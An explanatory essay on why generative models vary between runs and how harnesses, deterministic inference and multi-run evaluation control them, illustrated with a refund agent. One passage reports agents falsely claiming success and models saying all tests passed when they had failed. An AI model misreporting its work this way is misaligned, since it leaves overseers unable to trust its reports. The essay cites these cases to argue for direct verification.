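# Controlling nondeterministic generative models through the process around them

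## Controlling the process instead of the output

A generative model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of data, that produces text, code, images or other content. Most are nondeterministic, meaning the same request under the same visible settings can give different outputs. Ordinary business software rarely behaves this way. A payroll program given the same hours and wage prints the same pay slip, and a tester can work out the right figure before running it.

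For most tasks given to generative models, nobody can specify the right answer in advance. Thousands of different replies would serve an annoyed customer equally well. Designers therefore put much of their effort into the surrounding process, which consists of the ordinary software, rules and human steps that determine what the model sees, what it may do and what happens to its output. Engineers often call this layer a harness. It sets conditions that a result must meet and blocks certain actions, but leaves the wording to the model. This control is most urgent for large language models, which began by producing text and now also operate other software.

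### How a language model produces text

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count three tokens in the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). When a user types a question, software joins it to the operator's standing instructions, splits the combined text into tokens and feeds them to the model's neural network, which returns the probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

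Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* works through one such step with a vocabulary of only four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network scores the candidates: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the operator can set on some models. At τ = 1 the four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Two independent runs would agree on this token only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). The network predicts each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so an early difference can change everything after it.

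Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable token. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95. As τ approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, and in principle the same text then always leads to the same continuation. Developers seldom want this for open-ended writing, because the results are generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to matter. In practice, most settings are a compromise between greedy decoding and plain sampling.

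Temperature gives developers only limited control over a model's output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its programming reference *Method* that results vary somewhat even at temperature 0.0. Small differences in the underlying arithmetic are one cause. The setting is also restricted on some recent models. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. For the later Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit sampling settings such as temperature altogether. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) add that requests with those settings can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

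### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a generative model that works in a loop, choosing and using software tools until it finishes a task. The model itself changes very little. Jurafsky and Martin explain that actions such as a web search are added to the tokens it can generate. They reprint a run in which a model had to find out what else could control the program that Apple's remote control was made for. It searched for the program's name, "Front Row", but the search tool found no such page and listed similar titles. This reply became part of the text from which the model predicted its next step, a search for "Front Row (software)". The model found the article and answered that keyboard function keys could also control the program.

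In such a loop, the model produces a tool call, which is only a request that other software do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application sends the model a message and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a tool call, the call contains the name of a tool and the values to use, such as an order number. The application then performs the operation and sends back the result. This exchange repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

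When an application runs a tool itself, it can inspect the model's request and refuse it before execution. But for web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the application usually learns of the call after it has happened.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines an agent as a model and a harness. The harness presents observations, manages the text the model sees, runs the loop, carries out actions, stores state, and verifies and governs the whole system. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test for verification and governance. It counts a system as an agent harness only if at least one of its controls works without relying on the model to follow instructions.

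A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to answer customers' complaints. The agent has three tools, which look up an order, send a reply and issue a refund. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. In one run (a complete execution from request to final result), the agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $40 and arrived nine days ago. It then requests a $40 refund and sends an apology. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid. The refund goes through a payment company, and the shop cannot take it back.

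### Variation, unpredictability and the missing list

People who call a generative model nondeterministic may mean that its output varies between runs, that its output is hard to predict, or that nobody can list the acceptable outputs beforehand. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A model's output varies when the same input can produce different results. If the shop runs the kettle complaint twice, it may get two different apologies. Variation alone need not make a system hard to understand, since a die gives varying results but everyone knows the six possibilities. Predictability depends on what a person can know before the run. A model that always gave the same answer to the same complaint could still surprise the shop the first time a customer wrote in a mixture of Polish and English. In an essay on building products with generative AI, ThinkNimble argues that people often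 say "nondeterminism" when their problem is unpredictability, which arises because the model is an enormous function that nobody has mapped and is only made worse by randomness.

The list is missing because of the task, and it would be missing even if a human clerk wrote the replies. *Position* (2026), a paper on the respective uses of natural and formal languages, gives "use any reasonable color scheme" as an example of a request whose author doesn't care which of many results they get. Other parts of the same job may have a single right answer. Once the shop decides to refund the kettle in full, the amount is $40, and ordinary code can look it up.

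The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Making the model repeatable would help a developer reproduce a fault, but a repeatable model can still repeat a wrong refund. Testing it on more complaints would make it less surprising, but wouldn't produce a list of good apologies. An acceptance check, which tests whether the next step may use a result, can stand in for that list. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue on these grounds against starting with whether two runs produced identical outputs. They ask instead which differences affect later steps. Wording an apology differently doesn't change the shop's accounts, but refunding $400 instead of $40 does.

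### Training, text and process

A designer who wants fewer wrong refunds can work on the model's training, on the text it emits, or on the process around it.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the network. After a first stage of predicting ordinary text, developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better, and finally on problems with checkable answers. Training on the marked pairs, according to Jurafsky and Martin, raises the probability of the preferred responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. The shop probably cannot train the model, but it can try to steer the text by telling the agent in the prompt never to refund more than the price paid. This instruction shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, and other material in the same text can shift them back. *Grounded Inference*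 (O'Neill, 2026) points out that engineers tend to mistake such an instruction for the kind of command they give to a database.

Neither approach amounts to a prohibition, because softmax uses the exponential of each token's score, and the exponential of any finite score is greater than zero. Every token therefore keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. Software can remove tokens before sampling, but that restriction comes from ordinary code outside the network. Even unlikely errors can occur regularly at high volume. If one complaint in 10,000 led to an improper refund request, a shop with 50,000 complaints a month should expect about five such requests in that time.

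Prompts are weakest as a control when the model reports on its own work. De Macedo describes agents that meet an obstacle and falsely report success, and calls a polite instruction not to do so "the weakest of controls". In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2025) has had models report that all tests passed, only to find failures when he ran them himself. The remedy in both cases is to check directly whether the tests passed or the file changed, and to disregard the model's account.

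The process around a model can guarantee limits on what the system does, whereas training and prompting can only make violations less likely. Suppose the code that issues refunds first looks up the order, and refuses any request that exceeds the price paid or comes more than 30 days after delivery. Then no refund can break those two limits, whatever text the model writes. This holds even when the model makes a mistake or a customer has manipulated its output. It also holds if the model is replaced, which O'Neill observes providers can do behind the same interface without notice. The guarantee assumes that the code and the order records are correct, and that every refund passes through that code, a requirement long studied in computer security under the name "reference monitor".

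The guarantee is also narrow. The rule stops a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, but it allows a $40 refund for an undamaged kettle, because nothing in the shop's database shows whether the kettle cracked. It also allows a second $40 refund for the same kettle, unless the code counts earlier refunds. The rule does not cover the reply to the customer, which could be rude or promise a replacement that the shop does not stock.

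A process can satisfy any rule of this kind by refusing everything. A shop that refused every refund would never pay an improper one, but it would have no use for the agent. The quality of the model therefore still matters, because it largely determines how often a run passes the checks with a useful result. The process also affects how often this happens, since it shapes what the model sees and how it acts. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, whose developers substantially raised its score on a standard test by redesigning the interface between the model and the computer without changing the model.

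### Dependable services from unreliable parts

The engineers who built the internet would have found this approach familiar. Networks routinely lose packets, the small units in which data travels. Under the usual protocol, the sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. The receiving program gets either a complete stream in the right order or an error, even though the network itself is no more reliable than before. O'Neill describes conventional computing in general as a predictable environment built on unpredictable physical equipment. Other branches of engineering have never been able to assume perfect parts. Fowler mentions structural engineers, who build in tolerances for what they cannot measure, and process engineers, who expect workers to forget things sometimes. In a comment that Willison (2025) republished, a pseudonymous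 writer makes the same point about production lines, where a large part of the designer's job is detecting and reducing operators' mistakes. Fowler suggests that language models may be putting software engineers in the same position as other engineers.

Errors are harder to detect in a language model's output than in network traffic. A receiver can detect a missing packet from a gap in the numbering, and a damaged one from a checksum, a short number computed from the packet's contents. No checksum can distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one. A system can easily send the request to the model again, but it is hard to determine whether the new answer is better than the old one.

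### Where the refund agent's mistakes matter

How much checking a step deserves depends on how much harm a mistake there would do. In the shop, that harm ranges from none to irreparable.

| What happens | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two customers with the same complaint get differently worded apologies | Harmless | Both apologies do the job |
| The agent looks up the wrong order, then the right one | Harmless | A lookup changes nothing |
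| A draft reply gives a wrong delivery date, and a check catches it | Harmless | The shop discards the draft |
| A sent reply promises a refund that the policy excludes | Costly | The shop must pay or go back on its word |
| The agent turns down a valid claim | Costly | The shop can correct it, after annoying a customer |
| A sent reply contains another customer's address | Irreversible | The recipient has read it |
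| The agent refunds the same kettle twice | Irreversible | The shop cannot pull the money back |

How serious a mistake is depends on both the tool and what happens to its output. Looking up the wrong order is harmless until its contents reach a reply, and a wrong date matters only once the reply is sent. The shop can therefore often let the agent read, draft and start again without supervision, but it cannot do the same with refunds. Mandl and colleagues conclude that control may have to come before execution when nobody can reverse an effect or compensate for it. For the shop, that means checking each refund before the request reaches the payment company.

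## Why the same request gives different outputs

Sampling varies a model's output on purpose. In principle, an operator can easily remove this variation by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the seed, the starting number that determines the sequence a computer's random number generator produces. Yet people who do this still get different texts from the same request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) calls the remaining variation unintentional nondeterminism.

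The variation between outputs for the same request can be large enough to change results. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of a search program that calls a hosted model, with the program's own seed and starting samples held fixed. The scores still differed between runs on 23 of the 120 tasks.

### Rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates the effect with a format of three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format only has room for 1,250. Real formats keep more digits and lose the rest in the same way. Double-precision numbers, the usual kind in programming, carry about 16 digits, so near 10²⁰ neighbouring values lie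 more than 16,000 apart. This has an odd consequence:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer rounds the inner sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1 before it subtracts. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Unlike in ordinary mathematics, the order of addition changes the result. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

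Generating a single token takes billions of additions, which a GPU (a processor built for doing many calculations at once) divides among its processing units. Because of rounding, the order of the additions can change the result. However, the small programs that do this arithmetic, known as kernels, normally add in a fixed order when they get exactly the same input. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results agreed to the last bit. Many engineers had assumed that sums varied because the processing units finished in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this explanation is mostly wrong, so something else has to change the order.

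### Server load

The order changes mostly because of other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, because a GPU working on one at a time would be largely idle. Requests arrive and finish constantly, so the batch size keeps changing, and kernels divide the work differently for different sizes.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one request requires the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each unit computes whole sums in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits, so the same request can get slightly different scores for its next token depending on how busy the server is.

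A kernel is batch-invariant if this cannot happen. Suppose the kernel F processes a batch X of n requests, and the same request appears as item i of X and as item j of another batch X′ with m requests. Batch invariance requires that

F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j

to the last bit, for any sizes, positions and companions. Most standard kernels lack this property.

A difference in the last digits of the tokens' scores changes the text only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Once one token differs, the network predicts the next ones from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated replies to 350 requests one at a time, then again under ordinary batching. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs then differed again almost immediately.

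Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the texts diverged from there. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

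*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. The model used greedy decoding, which should produce the same output every time. The paper proposes storing the model in 16 bits but calculating with 32-bit numbers. Zhao and colleagues note that higher precision makes divergence rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

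### What determinism costs

A batch-invariant kernel has to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so it often cannot use the fastest order for a given batch. In Thinking Machines' speed test, one GPU answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42 seconds.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, then added deterministic modes of this kind. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode produced 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. They also found that it slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need a repeatable answer. When only one of eleven running requests needed one, output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

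Their own system, LLM-42 (January 2026), generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then periodically checks them by recomputing a fixed number, such as 64, in a single pass. Because that pass always has the same size, its order of addition never changes. LLM-42 releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. The check is fast because a network can process many known tokens at once, whereas it must generate new ones one by one. Operators can switch the check on for individual requests. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the ordinary mode.

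LLM-42's guarantee applies only while the sampling settings stay the same. The prototype cannot reuse stored calculations from earlier turns of a conversation, which is a real drawback for agents because they process the same growing text again at every step. It also does not work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a faster method drafts tokens and the main model checks them.

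CoRun (Zhao et al., August 2026) keeps the batch size fixed instead. Most fast kernels are position-invariant, meaning a request gets the same result in any slot of a batch as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates the replies in a batch with a fixed number of slots (256 in the main tests), filling empty slots with dummy tokens. It also ties each sequence of random numbers to a request, so sampled text is reproducible too. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels.

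CoRun guarantees the same output for a request regardless of the other requests, the order of arrival or the slot. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or the way the operator divides the model among GPUs, so a server upgrade can change every answer. CoRun also wastes computation when traffic is light. With a single active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padding exceeded 64 slots. It is therefore better suited to bulk testing and training than to a service with little traffic, such as a shop's chat service at night.

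The two teams disagree about how much LLM-42 slows generation when every request must be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels at high load, and on one model it had to discard 45% of the tokens it generated. They used different models and workloads, and each team was comparing its own system with a rival. It seems safe to conclude that determinism now adds little overhead when few requests need it. It still slows generation when all requests need it. In one of CoRun's tests, a generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for ordinary kernels and 88.4 for batch-invariant ones.

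A mode labelled "deterministic" may also give different results for the same request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, requests with the same prompt and sampler state get bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position both runs reach. They tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, splitting long prompts and reusing stored calculations. On a small Gemma model, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than either program's ordinary modes.

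### Tools that change and models that change

Deterministic servers guarantee the same output only for the same input text, and an agent's input includes the results of its tool calls. When the refund agent looks up an order, the record may list it as "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out that such changes can lead an agent to take different steps even when the model always chooses the most probable token.

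Web search is particularly unstable. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) used a hosted search service that can return different excerpts, rankings and websites for the same query on different days. The web changes, and the provider can change its ranking without notice, so nobody can repeat a whole run exactly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adds that websites often deliberately show different visitors different versions of a page, either to personalise it or to run experiments.

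*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concludes that a wrong answer does not by itself show that the model was at fault. To find out whether it was, developers need a record of what the tools returned, or an environment they can hold fixed. A recording can supply the old results only while the agent keeps making the same calls.

The model can also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title term for a change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. The change may be a new model, a new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests. All nine companies examined in the paper, which offer their own models to developers, provide versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several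 versions of the model since May 2024. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed does not prevent such changes, because these settings reduce variation within one version but cannot keep that version in service.

To see how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate, so they compared averages over successive periods and flagged only shifts far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and none of the providers they contacted explained the changes. The distinction may matter little to a developer,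 since any of these can alter the output.

### How small differences grow in an agent's run

A changed token may only alter a phrase in a single reply, but in an agent's run it can lead to a different tool call, whose result changes what the model sees from then on. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether a repair works. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

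Most published scores come from one run per problem. In this study, such a score depended heavily on luck: between the best and worst of ten identical runs, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers announce improvements of two or three points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each system a fair comparison needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

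σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and Δ is the improvement to detect. The constants z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later comparison of coding agents, followed this advice by running a single task 52 times for each pairing.

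The runs diverged early, typically within the first 1% of their length. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, a model at temperature 0 had to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted the function in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem. This one pair doesn't prove that the choice of verb decided the outcome, since the runs had many later chances to diverge.

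In R2E-Gym, the harness it was trained with, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on one try, 52.9% in at least one of five tries, and only 15.5% in all five. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success on each try, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The problems clearly differ a great deal, and the agent nearly always solves some and nearly never solves others. But for 37.4% of them (52.9 minus 15.5), five tries would give both successes and failures, so a developer who tried one of these problems once would learn little about how the next try would go.

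The strongest combination, Devstral-2 in a simple harness called nano-agent, was more consistent. It solved 63.5% of tasks on one try, 76.2% in at least one of five tries and 49.1% in all five. In the R2E-Gym harness, the same model solved only about 35%. At temperature 0 in that harness, allowing five tries instead of one raised its success rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study. Consistency therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

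Lowering the temperature did not make the scores more stable. The table gives the average share of problems solved and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
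| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six rows. DeepSWE-preview also performed much worse, losing almost half of its successes in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The other two models changed little, so developers have to test the setting on the model they use. Variation also makes a second try worthwhile, because an agent that repeated itself exactly would fail the same way every time.

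A deployed agent that searches product documentation and answers questions about it showed similar inconsistency in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026). The Adobe researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times, with the model, tools, documents and settings held fixed. The agent found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

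They then compared every pair of answers to the same question and traced the 8,092 pairs that differed in substance back to the first step where the runs diverged. In 43.9% of these pairs, that step was the document search. The most common difference was how many searches the agent launched at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. Most of the pairs diverged before the agent began to write. Only 18.0% first diverged when it wrote the answer, although these included 185 pairs with directly contradictory claims. Gupta and colleagues suggest making the search plan depend only on the question, but they have not tested this.

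A simpler system that searched only once found the right page just as often, in 61.8% of runs. The agent's answers were more complete, but the documents supported a smaller share of their claims (82.9%, against 95.7% for the simpler system). Another language model made these judgements, and nobody checked them against human ones. Finding the right page is also only a proxy for answering correctly, because an agent can answer correctly from a different page.

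### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability helps most when something has gone wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a developer who sees an agent fail may not know whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample or a condition in the environment. If the same input reproduces the failure, the developer can change one thing at a time and see what makes it disappear. Auditors also need repeatability when they want to retest a past decision. If they only want to know what the agent did, a complete log of the run is enough, even for a nondeterministic model.

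Determinism also helps in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers with the model and another uses them to adjust it. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens. In a Thinking Machines experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for the mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two programs' arithmetic matched to the last bit. A statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so determinism is not the only remedy.

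Consistent outputs can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition and still produce outputs that differ from what the model should compute. Even when the computation is faithful, an agent can be consistent by failing every time, as Abichandani and colleagues observe.

The guarantee also holds only if the text of the request is identical. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that preserved the meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalization, substantially altered models' performance. Two customers with the same cracked kettle will almost never describe it in the same words, so deterministic arithmetic does not ensure that they get the same decision.

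## Why acceptable outputs cannot be listed in advance

Even if the model always gave the same output for the same request, the shop would still need a specification that lets a tester decide whether any given output is acceptable for any given request. The shop couldn't get one by having an employee approve the model's answer to every possible complaint, because nobody can list all the complaints and the employee would be relying on judgement that the shop has never written down.

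### The number of possible replies

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, different sequences of 200 tokens, roughly the length of a short email. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but the acceptable ones are still far too many to list. If an apology has 20 places where the writer could choose among three equally good wordings, those choices alone give 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion.

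An infinite set of acceptable outputs can still be specified if somebody can state a rule that covers it. The rule for addition that children learn at school covers infinitely many correct sums. Nobody can state such a rule for acceptable apologies.

### Properties without a complete definition

The shop might require its replies to be helpful and faithful to the refund policy. A program can test parts of this, such as whether a reply gives the right amount, but other parts are harder to test. For example, if the policy excludes goods bought in a clearance sale, a reply could summarise the rest of the policy accurately but leave out the exclusion. Whether that reply misleads the customer depends on what they bought, and perhaps on what they plan to buy next.

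How much a mistake matters also varies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call the value of a response "context specific and subjective" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much.

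A request sometimes leaves out information needed to judge the reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Another user could type the same words and be satisfied with the same answer. A rule that uses only the request and the reply will therefore misjudge the answer for one of them.

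In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) distinguish flaws in an output, such as bugs in code, from mismatches between what a user wants, what the prompt expresses and what the model produces. They expect the mismatches to remain even if technical progress eliminates the flaws.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A programmer wrote the payroll program's rules, so a tester can read the code to see what it will do in an unusual case. A language model's behaviour comes from its training data instead. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) reports that even developers generally cannot see everything in that data, because it often runs to hundreds of terabytes. The effects of changing the data are also hard to predict. The paper cites a study in which filtering the data made one model less likely to produce harmful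 text but consistently worse on standard tests. Filtering can also keep a model from learning dialects.

In later training on people's preferences, developers often train a second model to predict those preferences and score the first model's replies. The second model can score any reply, but the score only estimates what a particular group of people would have preferred, so it does not supply the missing rule. In 2022, an OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to create and label such preferences. Ji and colleagues warn that a model trained on poorly designed feedback may learn to get high scores without producing what users want.

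The lack of written rules also makes failures hard to explain. O'Neill argues that if a model alters or drops a customer's record, an engineer cannot trace the logic that led to the change, and that guaranteed reproducibility would not solve this. The engineer could reproduce the fault but would find no faulty line of code to correct.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the request

Ordinary code can also react sharply to small changes. The shop's refund rule accepts a claim on day 30 and rejects it on day 31, but anyone can find that boundary by reading the rule. A language model's boundaries are not written down anywhere, so testers can find them only by trying different requests.

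Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that varying the prompt changed models' answers to individual questions while their overall accuracy stayed about the same. A stable average can therefore hide changes in which questions a model gets wrong. Ganesh et al. conclude that many false answers are random guesses rather than persistent misconceptions.

A test by Kalai and colleagues shows how much one added instruction can matter. They asked four of the most capable models at the time 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave no scoring rule, then added a note saying that abstaining would earn no credit, so the model should always make its best guess. Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%, while the share for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed by at most one percentage point. When the note instead offered half credit for abstaining,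 Grok 4's share of correct answers exceeded its share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points, up from 2.

The questions stayed the same, but these notes changed what the models were asked to do, so some reaction was desirable. But a developer reading the note could not have predicted that it would raise one model's accuracy by nine points and barely affect the others.

A designer might settle for controlling one measurable property of the output, such as its length. In *GENCTRL*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) test whether this works using control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems. In their example, a user asks for a string of five characters and the model answers "A string". Told that this has eight characters, it tries "Cake", and after another correction "Cakes". In their terms, a value is reachable from a given starting text if some series of prompts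 can produce it. A model is controllable over a set of values if it can reach them from every starting text or, in a looser version, from most starting texts.

Because nobody can work this out from the model's internals, they sample. To find the reachable values from one starting text, a tester needs at least m samples:

m ≥ max(N, log(α/N) / log(1 − p))

N is the number of possible values, p is the smallest probability worth detecting, and α is the accepted risk of missing a value at least that probable. With ten possible lengths and both p and α at 5%, the tester needs 104 samples. Cheng and colleagues applied the method to text and image models and found them seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. The results varied widely with the model, the task and the setting, so a designer who has shown that a prompt controls length in one application has little reason to assume that it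 will in another.

### A lower bound on false statements

Nobody can write the rule, and Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model cannot learn it from good examples either, even when every training example is correct and every statement is clearly either valid or false. Their result is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces, and it applies to a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, on ordinary text.

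In this analysis, the plausible texts form a finite set made up of valid texts V and errors E. These groups contain |V| and |E| texts. Training examples come from a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The trained model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

They then turn the model into a judge. Half of the texts in an imaginary test come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. The share of texts it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For any base model,

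err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares the model with its training data. If T is the set of texts that the judge accepts, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between the probability of T under the model and under the training distribution. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches how often it rains. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its data better by rescaling its probabilities.

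The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The valid texts that the judge rejects make up a share of the test equal to half the probability that p places below the threshold. The model's total probability below the threshold must be within δ of p's. At most |V|/|E| of it can go to valid texts, because each of them gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the model's probability of errors above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

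A person's birthday may happen to be missing from the training examples, even though the distribution they came from always states the date. Suppose the model then spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Of the possible responses, 364 are errors and two are valid, the true date and "I don't know". Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones. It misjudges half of the test, and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

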